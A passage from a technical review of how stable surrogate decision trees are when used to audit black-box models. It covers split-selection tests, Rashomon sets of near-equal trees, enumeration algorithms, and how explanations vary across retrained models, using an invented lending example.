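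| Mammography (961 cases) | 44% | 80% | 100% |
| Breast cancer (569 cases) | 11% | 14% | 94% |

Some of the variation among the ordinary trees was trivial. On the mammography data, the two most common structures, which together made up 64% of refits, differed only in the age band used at one of the lowest splits. But at least 27% of refits used the tumour's outline instead of its shape at the root, a difference an auditor would notice.

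The 14% seems surprisingly low, given that the split-by-split method achieved 69% on breast-cancer data in the earlier paper, with much larger trees and a stricter definition of a match. The lower cap is a likely reason, since the earlier trees could use five times as many inputs at each split. The forests and noise settings also differed. Zhou, Xu and Hooker suggest that methods which build a model one step at a time are worse at controlling the combined error of many tests. That may well be true, but the comparison doesn't separate it from the effect of the cap.

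The procedure needs only a pool of candidates and a loss, so it can be used on models other than trees. It also worked on falling rule lists, which are ordered if-then rules that pick out the highest-risk cases first. The most common list rose from 21% to 94% of refits on the mammography data and from 33% to 100% on the breast-cancer data. Short algebraic formulas also improved, from 66% to 83% and from 48% to 95%.

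The guarantee covers only the structures in the pool. For trees, a pool of 10 candidates gave good results, but the formulas needed at least 10,000 because the search for them easily gets stuck. The greedy algorithm also produces all the candidate trees, so if it never finds a tree that would match the model better, the procedure will miss that tree on every run.

### Why depth defeats the test

When Zhou, Xu and Hooker allowed seven levels of questions on the breast-cancer data, their procedure seemed to add no stability. So many of the larger trees performed about equally well that the test required more inputs than it was feasible to generate.

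They also prove a theorem about why this happens. For each pair of candidate trees, take the true difference in average loss and divide it by the standard deviation of that difference. Let $\eta$ be the smallest such ratio in the pool, ignoring signs, so that it measures the closest tie. For $N$ candidates, the probability that the test can't reach a decision with $n$ inputs is at most

$$N\sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi}\log\frac{N}{2\alpha}}\; e^{-n\eta^2/2}$$

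The risk that the procedure reaches no decision falls exponentially as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on the square of the margin in the closest comparison. The theorem also sets an upper limit on the size of the next sample, and that limit grows faster than the square of the number of candidates.

Deeper trees make both quantities worse. A full tree with three levels has 7 splits, and 30 features can be assigned to them in about 22 billion ways. With seven levels, there are 127 splits and more than 10¹⁸⁷ ways. Most of these trees would imitate the model badly, but a great many could be good and differ only slightly.

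The bound is more useful for showing this trend than for planning an audit. The proof drops terms that are negligible only when the sample is much larger than the minimum, and it treats the variances as known. It also takes into account the closest tie anywhere in the pool, even between two trees that could not be chosen.

The difficulty with depth matters because the finding an auditor wants may be near the bottom of the tree. Zhou and colleagues fitted an approximation tree to a random forest that predicts reoffending from the public COMPAS records. The tree splits mostly on age and the number of earlier offences. Race appears once, at the fourth level, in a branch that 918 of the 7,214 defendants reach. An auditor checking for racial bias would want to know how often that split reappears when the tree is refitted, and knowing how often the root split reappears would be little help.

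An auditor who can see inside a tree ensemble can avoid sampling by using the exact compilation that Vidal and Ferry describe. It produces the smallest equivalent tree, which may still be too big to read.

### Putting each split to a vote

Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, choose each split by vote instead of by the test. At each node, their algorithm typically draws 100 fresh pseudo-samples and finds the best split in each. It then uses the most common feature and the most common threshold. The share of votes for each feature measures first-level stability, and the spread of the chosen feature's thresholds measures second-level stability.

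Voting is a slightly inefficient way to break a near tie because it ignores the size of each lead. In the example with a gap of 0.002, 100 votes on 1,000 inputs each would choose the worse split about 5% of the time. Pooling the same 100,000 inputs into one sample reduces that to about 2%. But the better split would typically win by only about 58 votes to 42, so an auditor could see from the vote count that the root is in doubt, which a test result of "passed" would not show.

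Lu and Lee also prove that a split settles down as the pseudo-sample grows, provided that there is a single best split, the analyst samples uniformly across the range of each feature, and the algorithm is greedy. For a numerical feature that runs from $a$ to $b$, they give an approximate 95% interval for the best threshold of

$$\hat{x} \pm \frac{3(b-a)}{2(n-1)}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the estimated threshold. With incomes from 0 to 100,000 and about 10,000 inputs, that is plus or minus 15, which is remarkably precise. It is probably too precise for most models. Lu and Lee checked the interval on a function that jumps at a single point, where it worked well from 500 inputs upwards. A sharp jump is the easiest threshold to find. When a model's output changes gradually, many neighbouring thresholds score almost the same and the estimate should settle more slowly. The proofs also deal with one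 feature at a time, so they cover the choice between an income of 30,000 and one of 31,000, but not the choice between income and job tenure.

The evidence on the choice of feature comes from simulation. In a tree with nine stabilised splits, the winning feature received all the votes at eight splits and 97% at the ninth. But the data had only two features, so this wasn't a demanding test.

Drawing 100 samples at every node of a large tree would take too long, so Lu and Lee stabilise only the top splits, which people will read. Below them, ordinary subtrees grow as large as needed to match the model. An "explanation index" gives the share of the tree's total improvement in fit that comes from each split. For a random forest that predicts Boston house prices, the readable splits accounted for 74.5% of the total. For a support vector machine (another standard type of model) trained on the same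 data, the figure was only 26.3%, so someone who read only the stable splits would miss most of what that tree does.

The same example shows a drawback of uniform sampling. Two of the readable splits in the second tree led to branches that contained no real houses, and Lu and Lee advise ignoring those branches. When Zhou, Xu and Hooker drew each feature independently, the structures of three-level trees became more repeatable, because the inputs covered more of the feature space and brought out differences between candidates. Some of those differences may involve combinations of features that hardly ever occur. An analyst can therefore make a tree more stable by testing the model on less realistic inputs, and a reader who sees only the stability figure would not know that this had been done.

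Stability can also come from a surrogate that is too simple to vary much. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* compares three kinds of local surrogate by how similar their explanations are over repeated runs, and nearly all the scores are above 0.95 out of 1. The paper attributes much of this stability to inflexibility. On a diabetes dataset, the ordinary decision tree had an R² of only 0.562 against the audited model, compared with 0.920 for a more flexible tree.

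A more recent method reports the variation instead of trying to remove it. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) fits a model with few features around each case, then refits it many times with random noise added to the fitting problem. This gives the probability that each feature appears in the explanation, and the paper proves that these probabilities are stable under small changes to the training data. The local models aren't trees, but an auditor could similarly report a probability for each split in a surrogate tree.

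Lu and Lee think that exact ties are rare in practice, and that either split is a reasonable choice when two are equally good. That is reasonable for the predictive claim, but not for the explanatory one if the two splits suggest different reasons. In the breast-cancer trees, the whole-tree test put the radius of the cell nuclei at the root in 94 refits and their perimeter in the other six, while the most common trees from the split-by-split method all started with the perimeter. This disagreement is harmless because radius and perimeter measure nearly the same thing. If the two features were income and age, a larger sample could show that income gave the better split, but it would not make the difference between them any larger, and a reader shown only the winning tree would not know that age had come so close.

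## How many other trees describe the model almost as well?

Features other than age may also have come close to income. To explain why the lender's model refuses people, an auditor needs to know how many other trees match the model almost as well as the selected tree, and whether they lead to the same explanation.

### The Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman described the general problem in a 2001 paper on the "two cultures" of statistical modelling. Breiman noticed that many different models of the same data often have about the same error rate, and called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one killing. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, likens it to a lack of identification in causal inference, where several causal models fit the observed data and nothing in the data shows which is right. (The effect also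 makes retrained copies of one network behave differently, which is a separate problem for audits.)

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained several types of model to predict loan defaults from 23 features. To see what each model relied on, they shuffled the values of one feature at a time and recorded how much the model's loss grew. A figure of 1.18 means the loss rose by 18%, and 1.00 means the model did not rely on the feature.

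| Model | Accuracy | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Additive risk model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Someone who saw only the logistic regression would name revolving credit as the main sign of a risky borrower, but the additive model is about as accurate and doesn't rely on it.

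### The surrogate Rashomon set

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turn Breiman's observation into a definition. Take a class of models $\mathcal{G}$, a loss $L$, and a reference model $g_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the best one in the class. The Rashomon set for a tolerance $\epsilon$ is

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\, g \in \mathcal{G} : \mathbb{E}\,L(g,Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(g_{\text{ref}},Z) + \epsilon \,\}$$

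where $Z$ is a random case with its features and its true outcome, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the population. In practice the analyst estimates these averages from a sample.

To adapt this to surrogates, replace the true outcome with the audited model's answer. If the loss is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, then the average loss is one minus fidelity. For the trees $\mathcal{T}_d$ with at most $d$ levels of questions, the surrogate Rashomon set of an audited model $f$ is

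$$\mathcal{R}_f(\epsilon) = \{\, T \in \mathcal{T}_d : \text{fidelity}(T) \ge \text{fidelity}(T^*) - \epsilon \,\}$$

where $T^*$ is the tree with the highest fidelity. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the set for the invented lender contains the income tree (80%) and the job-tenure tree (79%). Its membership depends on the input distribution and the size limit as well as the tolerance, so an auditor would have to state all three.

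Nobody seems to have published an enumeration of this set for surrogate trees. In the closest work, Fisher and colleagues fitted flexible models (not trees) to the scores produced by COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. They calculated bounds on how heavily any model in their class could rely on race and sex and still predict the scores relatively well. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the good imitations relies on those features as much as COMPAS does, which is a strong assumption because Tan and colleagues could not mimic COMPAS closely.

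### Reproducible but not unique

Given enough queries, the split-by-split and whole-tree tests can find the better of two candidates, however small the difference. More queries therefore make the same tree win more often, but they don't change which rival trees belong to the surrogate Rashomon set. A rival belongs if its true gap in fidelity is no larger than $\epsilon$, and that gap doesn't depend on the number of queries.

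Suppose one tree matches the lender's model on 93.1% of inputs and another on 93.0%, and their predictions differ for 5% of applicants. The whole-tree test needs about 271,000 queries to tell them apart at the 5% level, fewer than Zhou and colleagues allowed for a single split. If the better-matching tree splits on income and the other on age, the auditor can now reliably reproduce the income tree, but that gives the auditor little reason to tell a regulator that the model bases its decisions on income and not on age.

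Testing can also hide other trees that describe the model almost as well. On the depression questionnaire, it cut the number of distinct trees in 100 refits from 100 to six. Fidelity was broadly similar with and without testing, so many of the original 100 trees probably still belong to the surrogate Rashomon set at a tolerance of a few points, although some differ only in a cut-off. An auditor who saw a few of them would have known not to read much into any one tree.

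If one tree describes the model several points better than every other tree, a modest sample will reproduce it. So when the tree keeps changing on large samples, other trees almost certainly describe the model almost as well, though such trees may also exist when the tree is stable.

### A tree with 98% fidelity and the wrong feature

Suppose the lender's model refuses everyone who has lived in the country for less than three years, and uses no other information. The records also show how long each applicant has had a domestic credit account. Among 1,000 applicants, the two features line up closely:

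| | Credit history under two years | Credit history of two years or more | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident under three years | 190 | 10 | Refuse |
| Resident three years or more | 10 | 790 | Approve |

A tree that splits only on credit history matches the model on 980 of the 1,000 applicants, for a fidelity of 98%. Someone reading it would conclude that the lender rejects people with thin credit files, as many lenders do. The tree that splits on residence has 100% fidelity and points to possible discrimination by national origin.

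In this simple case, the tests would find the right tree. The two trees differ on 2% of applicants, and the residence tree matches the model on all of them, so the whole-tree test needs only about 265 queries. An auditor who suspected the problem could find the right tree faster by querying the model on applicants whose residence and credit history suggest opposite decisions. The credit-history tree is wrong about all of these applicants, but they are too rare to reduce its overall fidelity much. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) mentions a related measure called internal fidelity, which compares how much each feature contributes to the surrogate's output and to the black box's.

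These checks only help if the auditor can query the model and knows which rival tree to check. They also don't help if the search leaves out the right tree. Suppose the analyst has recorded length of residence in bands, with boundaries at two and five years. If 50 of the refused applicants have been resident for between two and three years, a split at two years gets those 50 wrong and has 95% fidelity. Suppose the split at five years does no better. The one-question tree with the highest fidelity is then the one that splits on credit history, at 98%, and practically every refit of a large enough sample will select it, even though the model does not use credit history.

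### Listing every good tree

Refitting the tree many times on resampled data misses most of the rival trees. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, compared several sampling and refitting methods with a complete enumeration. On Monk2, a small puzzle dataset, the enumeration found about 10⁸ trees in 46 seconds, while one sampling method found 488 distinct trees in the same time. Other methods found about 20,000. Most of the trees from the sampling and refitting methods were not good enough to count as rivals.

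The enumeration came from an algorithm called TreeFARMS, the first to list the whole Rashomon set for small decision trees. It gives each tree a score, where lower is better:

$$\text{score}(T) = \text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps trees small. At $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf has to correct at least 1% of all cases to offset its penalty. TreeFARMS first finds the best possible score, then sets a threshold some percentage above it, and has to find every tree that scores below the threshold.

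TreeFARMS can't check every tree individually, because 20 yes/no features allow about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four. Instead, it builds trees piece by piece and abandons a partial tree once no completion could score close enough to the best. Suppose the best score is 0.100 and the tolerance is 5%, so the threshold is 0.105. A partial tree with five leaves has a penalty of 0.05. If its finished leaves already misclassify 6% of all cases, its score will be at least 0.11, even if the unfinished parts make no errors. TreeFARMS therefore discards it and every larger tree that could be built from it.

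A second bound uses cases with identical features but different labels. No tree can separate them, so every tree must get some of them wrong. In a surrogate, such cases would appear when the audited model uses information that the tree lacks, or when coarse bands make different applicants look the same.

For the COMPAS reoffending data, with $\lambda = 0.005$ and a tolerance of 15%, Xin and colleagues report a set of 10¹² trees, too many to hold in memory. The set contains fewer than 10¹² different explanations, because trees count separately even when they differ only in the order of their splits or have neighbouring cut-offs.

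An auditor would need to be careful with the tolerance because it is a percentage of the best score. In the residence example with $\lambda = 0.01$, the residence tree has two leaves and no errors, so it scores 0.02. The credit-history tree's fidelity is only two percentage points lower, but its score is twice as high, at 0.04. A 15% tolerance would therefore exclude it, and the auditor would see no sign of a proxy. For surrogates with high fidelity, a tolerance in percentage points makes more sense.

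#### Faster algorithms

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) introduced an algorithm that made the enumeration up to 100 times faster and produced the trees from best to worst. It keeps a sorted list of good subtrees for each branch and combines them only when it needs the next tree. Because the trees come in order, an auditor could stop at the first one that gives a different reason. In tests on 30 datasets, with up to a million trees for each, most runs took under 10 seconds, even for trees five levels deep.

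They also tested how well the single best tree represents the others. They ranked features by how much worse the trees became without each feature, first using only the best tree and then the top 10,000. The five most important features largely agreed on 19 of 29 datasets (a Jaccard index of at least 0.8, meaning the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either). The full rankings agreed closely on only 5. Using the top 100 trees instead of only the best one raised these counts to 26 and 17. These trees predicted real outcomes rather than a black-box model's outputs, but the result suggests that even an auditor with the provably best tree could rank the features differently from someone who looked at more of the top trees.

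SORTeD still slows down badly when there are hundreds of features. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, give up the guarantee of a complete list in exchange for speed. For each possible split, PRAXIS uses a fast method to complete a good tree below it, and drops the split if even that tree is over the threshold. Every tree it returns is good enough, but it can miss some. Where an exact algorithm could finish and provide a check, PRAXIS found over 98% of the set on average for every dataset. The table compares running times for trees of up to five levels, with $\lambda = 0.02$ and a tolerance of 3%:

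| Dataset | Rows | Yes/no features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 97 | Did not finish | 30 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Adult income | 48,842 | 209 | Did not finish | 16 hours | 5 minutes |
| Customer churn | 5,000 | 472 | Did not finish | 34 hours | 35 seconds |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 11 million | 84 | Did not finish | Did not finish | 40 minutes |

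"Did not finish" means the run exceeded 90 hours or 200 GB of memory. PRAXIS also handled trees with seven levels in 11 seconds on datasets where SORTeD ran for 150 hours without finishing. The Higgs result matters for surrogates because a pseudo-sample can easily have millions of rows.

TreeFARMS, SORTeD and PRAXIS all need yes/no features, so the analyst must choose cut-offs for income or age before the search begins. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) removes that step. If moving a cut-off sends $k$ cases down the other branch, the lowest achievable number of errors changes by at most $k$. So when the best tree using a cut-off makes 50 more errors than the threshold allows, the algorithm can skip neighbouring cut-offs that would move fewer than 50 cases.

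On a bike-rental dataset with 279 possible cut-offs, ArborEnum's exact version took 23 minutes and SORTeD took 24 hours. On a credit dataset with 174,581 cut-offs, the exact version did not finish in 100 hours, but an approximate version took about a minute. Across 20 datasets and three leaf penalties, the approximate version found on average at least 94.5% of the trees found by the best method that finished. The experiments also showed that coarse cut-offs can leave important features out of the set altogether, much as the residence bands did.

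These running times make it realistic to enumerate a surrogate Rashomon set, since the only change to the input is to replace the outcomes with the audited model's predictions. But the trees in these tests have fewer leaves than their depth allows. At $\lambda = 0.02$, a full five-level tree with 32 leaves would have a penalty of 0.64, which is higher than the error from guessing. A fault that affects 1% of cases would not get its own leaf in the best tree. An auditor looking for rare faults would have to lower $\lambda$, which makes the search slower and the set larger.

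### Does a model without noise have fewer rivals?

The counts for COMPAS come from trees that predict what people went on to do, and two people with identical records may do different things. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this sort of noise enlarges the Rashomon set. The researchers randomly flipped up to 25% of the labels in each of 12 datasets and used TreeFARMS to list the good trees of depth four, repeating each noise level 25 times. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise.

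If each label flips with probability $\rho$, a tree's expected error rate changes from $e$ to $\rho + (1-2\rho)e$. This multiplies the expected gap between any two trees' error rates by $1-2\rho$. Flipping a quarter of the labels, for example, halves a two-point gap to one point, so more trees are likely to fall within the same tolerance of the best one.

An audited model that always gives the same answer to the same input adds no label noise. Other things being equal, its surrogate tree should then have fewer close rivals than a tree that predicts the noisy real outcomes from the same features. This is an inference, because Semenova and colleagues did not study surrogates. They also acknowledge that the link between noise and the size of the set of rivals rests mostly on experiments.

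Most of the remaining rivals probably exist for two reasons. First, correlated features, such as residence and credit history, can stand in for each other whether or not the labels are noisy. Second, a five-level tree is too small to reproduce everything the audited model does. When the model gives applicants in the same leaf different answers because of distinctions the tree can't represent, those differences act like noise, and many trees can fit them about equally badly. A feature missing from the records has the same effect.

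The Monk2 dataset suggests that poor fit alone, without noisy labels, can result in a very large number of trees that score close to the best. A case in Monk2 is positive if exactly two of its six attributes take their first value. A small tree represents this rule badly because the rule requires counting across all six attributes. About 10⁸ trees came within 10% of the best score.

A theorem from Semenova and colleagues points the same way. For every distinct pattern of predictions that the set can produce, they measure the share of cases on which it differs from each of the other patterns. If the best model has error rate $\hat{L}$ and the tolerance is $\theta$, the average difference is at most

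$$2(\hat{L}+\theta)\left(1-(\hat{L}+\theta)\right) + 2\theta$$

The theorem depends only on the best model's error rate, whether noise or misfit caused the errors. It should therefore apply to surrogates, with $\hat{L}$ equal to one minus the best tree's fidelity. With 80% fidelity and a tolerance of one percentage point, the good trees could differ on up to 35% of inputs on average. At 99% fidelity and the same tolerance, a simpler argument gives a tighter limit. Each good tree disagrees with the black-box model on at most 2% of inputs, so no two can differ on more than 4%.

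High fidelity therefore limits how much the rival trees' predictions can differ on inputs like those in the test, but the trees can still use different features to reach them. For example, the residence and credit-history trees differ on only 2% of applicants.

### Do the rivals pick out the same people?

A defender of surrogate trees might reply that rival trees often describe the same group with different rules. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) provides some evidence for this from medical data. The study trained small ensembles of trees on different subsets of the same patients, then looked for pairs of rules that used different features but selected nearly the same people. It measured overlap as the number of patients both rules select, divided by the number at least one selects.

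One pair of breast-cancer rules differed mainly in whether they used variation in the radius of the cell nuclei or variation in their area, and the overlap was 0.987. Another pair swapped the largest radius for the largest perimeter, with an overlap of 0.984. The exact combinations of features were unstable, and even the most common appeared in only about 3 of the 15 fits. But all 15 fits included rules that combined the size of the nuclei with the irregularity of their boundaries. An auditor who grouped the features in this way would therefore count one explanation instead of many different trees.

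Those two pairs are selected examples, and the models learned from diagnoses, not from another model's answers. Overlap in the study's other examples ranged from 0.857 to 1.000. Two models with matching rules can also differ elsewhere. Krishnamoorthy removed one feature at a time and refitted the model on the same patients. The ten alternatives selected for comparison were all about as accurate as the original, but they changed which patients ranked as highest risk more on the breast-cancer data than on the heart-disease data.

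The reply works for interchangeable measurements such as radius and perimeter. In the lending example, the overlap between recent arrivals and people with short credit histories is 190 out of 210, or 0.90. Even an overlap of 0.99 would not make the two rules equivalent in a discrimination case. The overlap also depends on who applies. If banks began opening accounts for people on the day they arrived, more recent arrivals would have a credit history of over two years, and the credit-history tree would become less faithful even though the lender's model had not changed.

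## Does the explanation survive when the model is retrained?

The lender may also retrain its model as new records arrive, and the new version can be as accurate as the old one while treating some people differently.

An auditor has good reason to ignore the models a lender might have trained instead, because an audit usually concerns the model in use. If that model refuses recent arrivals, it doesn't matter that an equally accurate model that nobody deployed would have approved them. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) make a similar argument in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers on equally good models. They argue that a set of such models matters only where choosing a different one would change something in the real world.

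This objection works for a finding about one version of one model, but many findings have to apply more widely. An explanation may need to hold after the next update. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of recourse, which is advice to a refused applicant about what would change the decision. Someone who spends a year raising their income on that advice may still be refused under the new model. A vendor might also sell a credit model to several banks and retrain it on each bank's customers, so an audit of one copy would be weak evidence about the others. And people often read an explanation as a fact about the world, for example that heavy use of revolving credit leads to default. This is risky, because one of the most accurate loan-default models that Rudin and colleagues compared did not rely on revolving credit at all.

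### When to stop growing the tree

Zhou and colleagues wanted their approximation trees to show the patterns in the data as well as the behaviour of the random forest trained on it. A forest also picks up accidents in its training records, and a deep enough surrogate tree will copy them. Their stopping rule tests whether the forest's predictions inside a leaf vary by more than such accidents would explain:

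1. Generate ten inputs that fall in the leaf, and record the forest's prediction for each.
2. Estimate how much those ten predictions would vary if someone trained the forest on a new sample of records.
3. Test whether the differences among the predictions are larger than that variation would produce.
4. Repeat with ten sets of inputs and average the p-values. If the average is large, stop splitting.

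With $s$ inputs, the test statistic is

$$t = (C\hat{\mu})^{\top}\,(C\hat{\Sigma}C)^{+}\,(C\hat{\mu})$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ lists the predictions, $C$ subtracts their average, $\hat{\Sigma}$ is the estimated covariance matrix from step 2, and $+$ marks a pseudo-inverse. If the expected prediction is the same throughout the leaf, $t$ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with $s-1$ degrees of freedom. (The preprint has an ordinary inverse and $s$ degrees of freedom, but the centred predictions always add up to zero, so the ordinary inverse doesn't exist.)

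Suppose the forest's refusal probabilities for ten applicants have a standard deviation of 0.03. If each prediction also has a standard error of 0.03, and the errors are independent, then $t$ is 9 and the p-value is 0.44, so the tree should stop splitting them. If the standard error is only 0.015, $t$ is 36 and the p-value is below 0.0001, so the differences in the forest's predictions for these applicants would probably survive retraining.

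Zhou and colleagues tested the rule on 500 simulated datasets of 1,000 records, each with two features. The outcome averaged −1 when the first feature was below 0.5 and +1 otherwise, with noise of standard deviation 1. The second feature had no effect, so the correct tree has one split. At the 5% level, the rule allowed a split at the root in 497 of the 500 trees and never allowed a second split.

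The rule split none of the 1,000 branches below the root in the 500 trees, whereas an exact 5% test would wrongly split about 50. This is because the rule averages ten p-values, and these averages tend to be close to 0.5 when there is no real difference. The rule is therefore cautious and might stop too early when the real differences are weaker than in this simulation.

On real data, the test rarely gave a reason to stop splitting. All 14 splits in the depression tree had p-values below 0.00001, and 14 of the 15 in the reoffending tree were below 0.05. Both trees stopped because they reached their depth limit. The split on race in the reoffending tree had a p-value of 0.015, which suggests that a forest trained on new records would still distinguish among the 918 defendants at that point. The test only checks whether predictions vary, so it doesn't show that the new forest would use race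 to distinguish them.

The rule can also mislead an auditor who cares only about the deployed forest. Suppose the lender's forest refuses a small group of self-employed applicants because of a few odd training records. Most forests trained on other records would approve these applicants, so the refusals look like sampling noise, and the rule may stop the tree before it separates the group, even though the deployed forest does refuse them.

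### Why most models can't use the rule

A random forest makes step 2 possible because each of its trees learns from a different subset of the records. The analyst can estimate how much a given record moved the prediction by comparing the trees that used it with those that didn't. The infinitesimal jackknife combines these effects over all the records to estimate how much the prediction would vary across training datasets. *Asymptotic Theory for Random Forests* (2014) compares this estimate with the actual variation among forests trained on 100 simulated datasets, and concludes that the estimate can be accurate.

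*Scalable and Efficient Hypothesis Testing with Random Forests* (2019) reports that one software package often returned an impossible negative variance for a prediction at a single point. It also cites an earlier warning that joint tests become infeasible beyond 20 or 30 points. Zhou and colleagues used only ten points at a time and, in their simulation, grew 10,000 trees per forest to stabilize the estimate.

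The calculation requires each tree's separate prediction and a list of the records used to train that tree. An auditor who can only query the model has neither.

Most other models offer nothing similar to compare. A neural network usually comes from a single training run on all the data, so the finished network doesn't show what it would have done without a particular record. Zhou and colleagues say the rule would work for any model with a suitable variance estimate and a proof that its predictions are approximately normally distributed. They mention a modified form of boosting as a candidate, but know of few such results.

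Even for forests, an auditor can't use the rule to determine whether the tree would stay the same if the forest were retrained. The rule uses variation in the training data only to set where the tree ends, not to choose its splits. Zhou and colleagues left open whether a forest trained on a new sample would have a different approximation tree.

A small change to the earlier formula for a near tie shows why this matters. Let $\delta$ now be the average gap between two splits over many retrained models, and let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of that gap from one model to the next. The split that is worse on average comes out ahead with probability

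$$P \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}}\right)$$

With the earlier values, $\delta = 0.002$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, and an assumed $\tau = 0.004$, the probability is 42% after 1,000 queries and still 31% with unlimited queries. If the model never changed, unlimited queries would reduce it to zero. Estimating $\tau$ requires retraining the model several times, which usually only the owner can do.

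### How much do explanations of equally good models differ?

In several studies, researchers trained many models for the same task and compared their explanations. The explanations were feature scores, not surrogate trees, so the evidence is indirect. The most common scoring method is SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features according to how much each one changes it, averaged over combinations of the others. LIME instead fits a local surrogate, usually a linear model, around one input.

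Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, studied models that predict a car's actions from the objects around it, using 2,131 real driving scenes. They trained 100 boosted-tree models, all within 2% of each other in performance. They also trained 116 graph neural networks and kept the 32 that came within 5% of the best. For each scene, they ranked more than 40 features by each model's SHAP scores and used Kendall's W to measure how closely the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning they were identical.

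W averaged 0.32 for the boosted trees and 0.07 for the networks. These values correspond to average rank correlations between two models of about 0.31 and 0.04, so one network's ranking barely predicted another's. Counting only correct predictions raised W to 0.40 and 0.14. Part of the networks' increase may be an artefact, because random rankings from $m$ models give an average W of $1/m$, and excluding incorrect predictions leaves fewer networks to compare.

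The paper reports that the models agreed better on the most influential features, with a kappa of 0.6 to 0.9 (where 1 is perfect agreement), and presents this as reassuring. But the version of kappa it cites assumes that a model choosing at random would mark half of all features as important. If each model picked one of 42 features at random, kappa would be about 0.91, and with five picks it would be 0.58. The boosted trees' agreement held up better as the list of top features grew longer, so it is probably not due to chance alone.

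Explanations can change even if the owner retrains on the same records. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) kept the training data fixed and varied only the randomness in training. For each setting, they trained 100 networks, changing the starting weights, the order of the data, the units that training temporarily switches off (dropout), or all three.

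On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the networks' average accuracy was about 86% and varied by half a percentage point or less. But on up to about half of the test images, at least two networks gave different answers. An image counts even if only one network differs from the rest, so typical pairs disagree much less. Two networks that are each right on 86% of images can differ on at most 28% of them.

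Apicella and colleagues then compared explanations for pairs of networks that gave the same answer to the same input. On tabular data, the kind a lender has, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap between the two networks' top features more than changing the data order or dropout did. It also led to more disagreement in predictions, although fewer of the resulting networks were close to the best in accuracy. The number of near-equal models therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much they differ. On images, the sources of randomness had more similar effects, but the study used a different type of network there, so the reason is unclear.

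#### Are the differences real?

When two models have different explanations, the models may differ or the explanation method may be unreliable. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tried to separate these possibilities. They trained 85 models of six types on each of two datasets and kept those whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best. If SHAP puts income first for one model and location first for another, then a small change to income should move the first model's prediction more, and a small change to location should move the second's more. The table shows how often pairs of models had different top features, and how often the expected difference in sensitivity was missing:

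| Dataset | Near-equal models | Method | Different top feature | Share of those without matching sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 16 | SHAP | 10% | 76% |
| California house prices | 16 | LIME | 3% | 72% |
| Red wine quality | 27 | SHAP | 12% | 66% |
| Red wine quality | 27 | LIME | under 1% | too few cases |

These failure rates are close to the 75% that guessing would produce, since both halves of the comparison would come out as expected only 25% of the time if each were an independent coin toss. Most of the disagreements between SHAP explanations here therefore seem to come from SHAP, not from the models. However, the study used only 50 test inputs per dataset, and the 16 house-price models may have been unusually similar because all were forms of boosting.

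Agreement between explanations can also mislead. On the wine data, when two models had the same top feature, changing that feature moved their predictions in opposite directions about 14% of the time. Spieker and colleagues could not tell whether the near-perfect agreement under LIME meant that one feature dominates or that LIME hides differences between the models. Similarly, if a small surrogate tree stays the same after an update, the model's decision logic may be unchanged, or the tree may be too coarse to show the change.

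#### Does more training data help?

*Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) trained models on samples of increasing size from five public datasets and compared their SHAP explanations. With fewer than 128 records, the explanations varied widely. On three datasets, they agreed more as the samples grew. On a fourth, about student performance, the explanations already agreed when the samples were very small. On the fifth, a German credit dataset, none of the models predicted well and the explanations did not clearly converge.

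The consensus was the average of the models' own explanations at the largest sample size, so some convergence towards it was built in. Agreement is also weak evidence about the world, because inaccurate models can agree. Poiret and colleagues found high agreement in some small samples where the models predicted poorly, and agreement fell before rising again as they added data.

### The pool of good trees changes slowly

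The best tree may change after retraining even if the collection of good trees hardly does. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove this for models of any class that learn from data. If two datasets of $n$ records differ in at most $K$ of them, then

$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}_S(\epsilon) \subseteq \hat{\mathcal{R}}_{S'}\left(\epsilon + \frac{2K}{n}\right)$$

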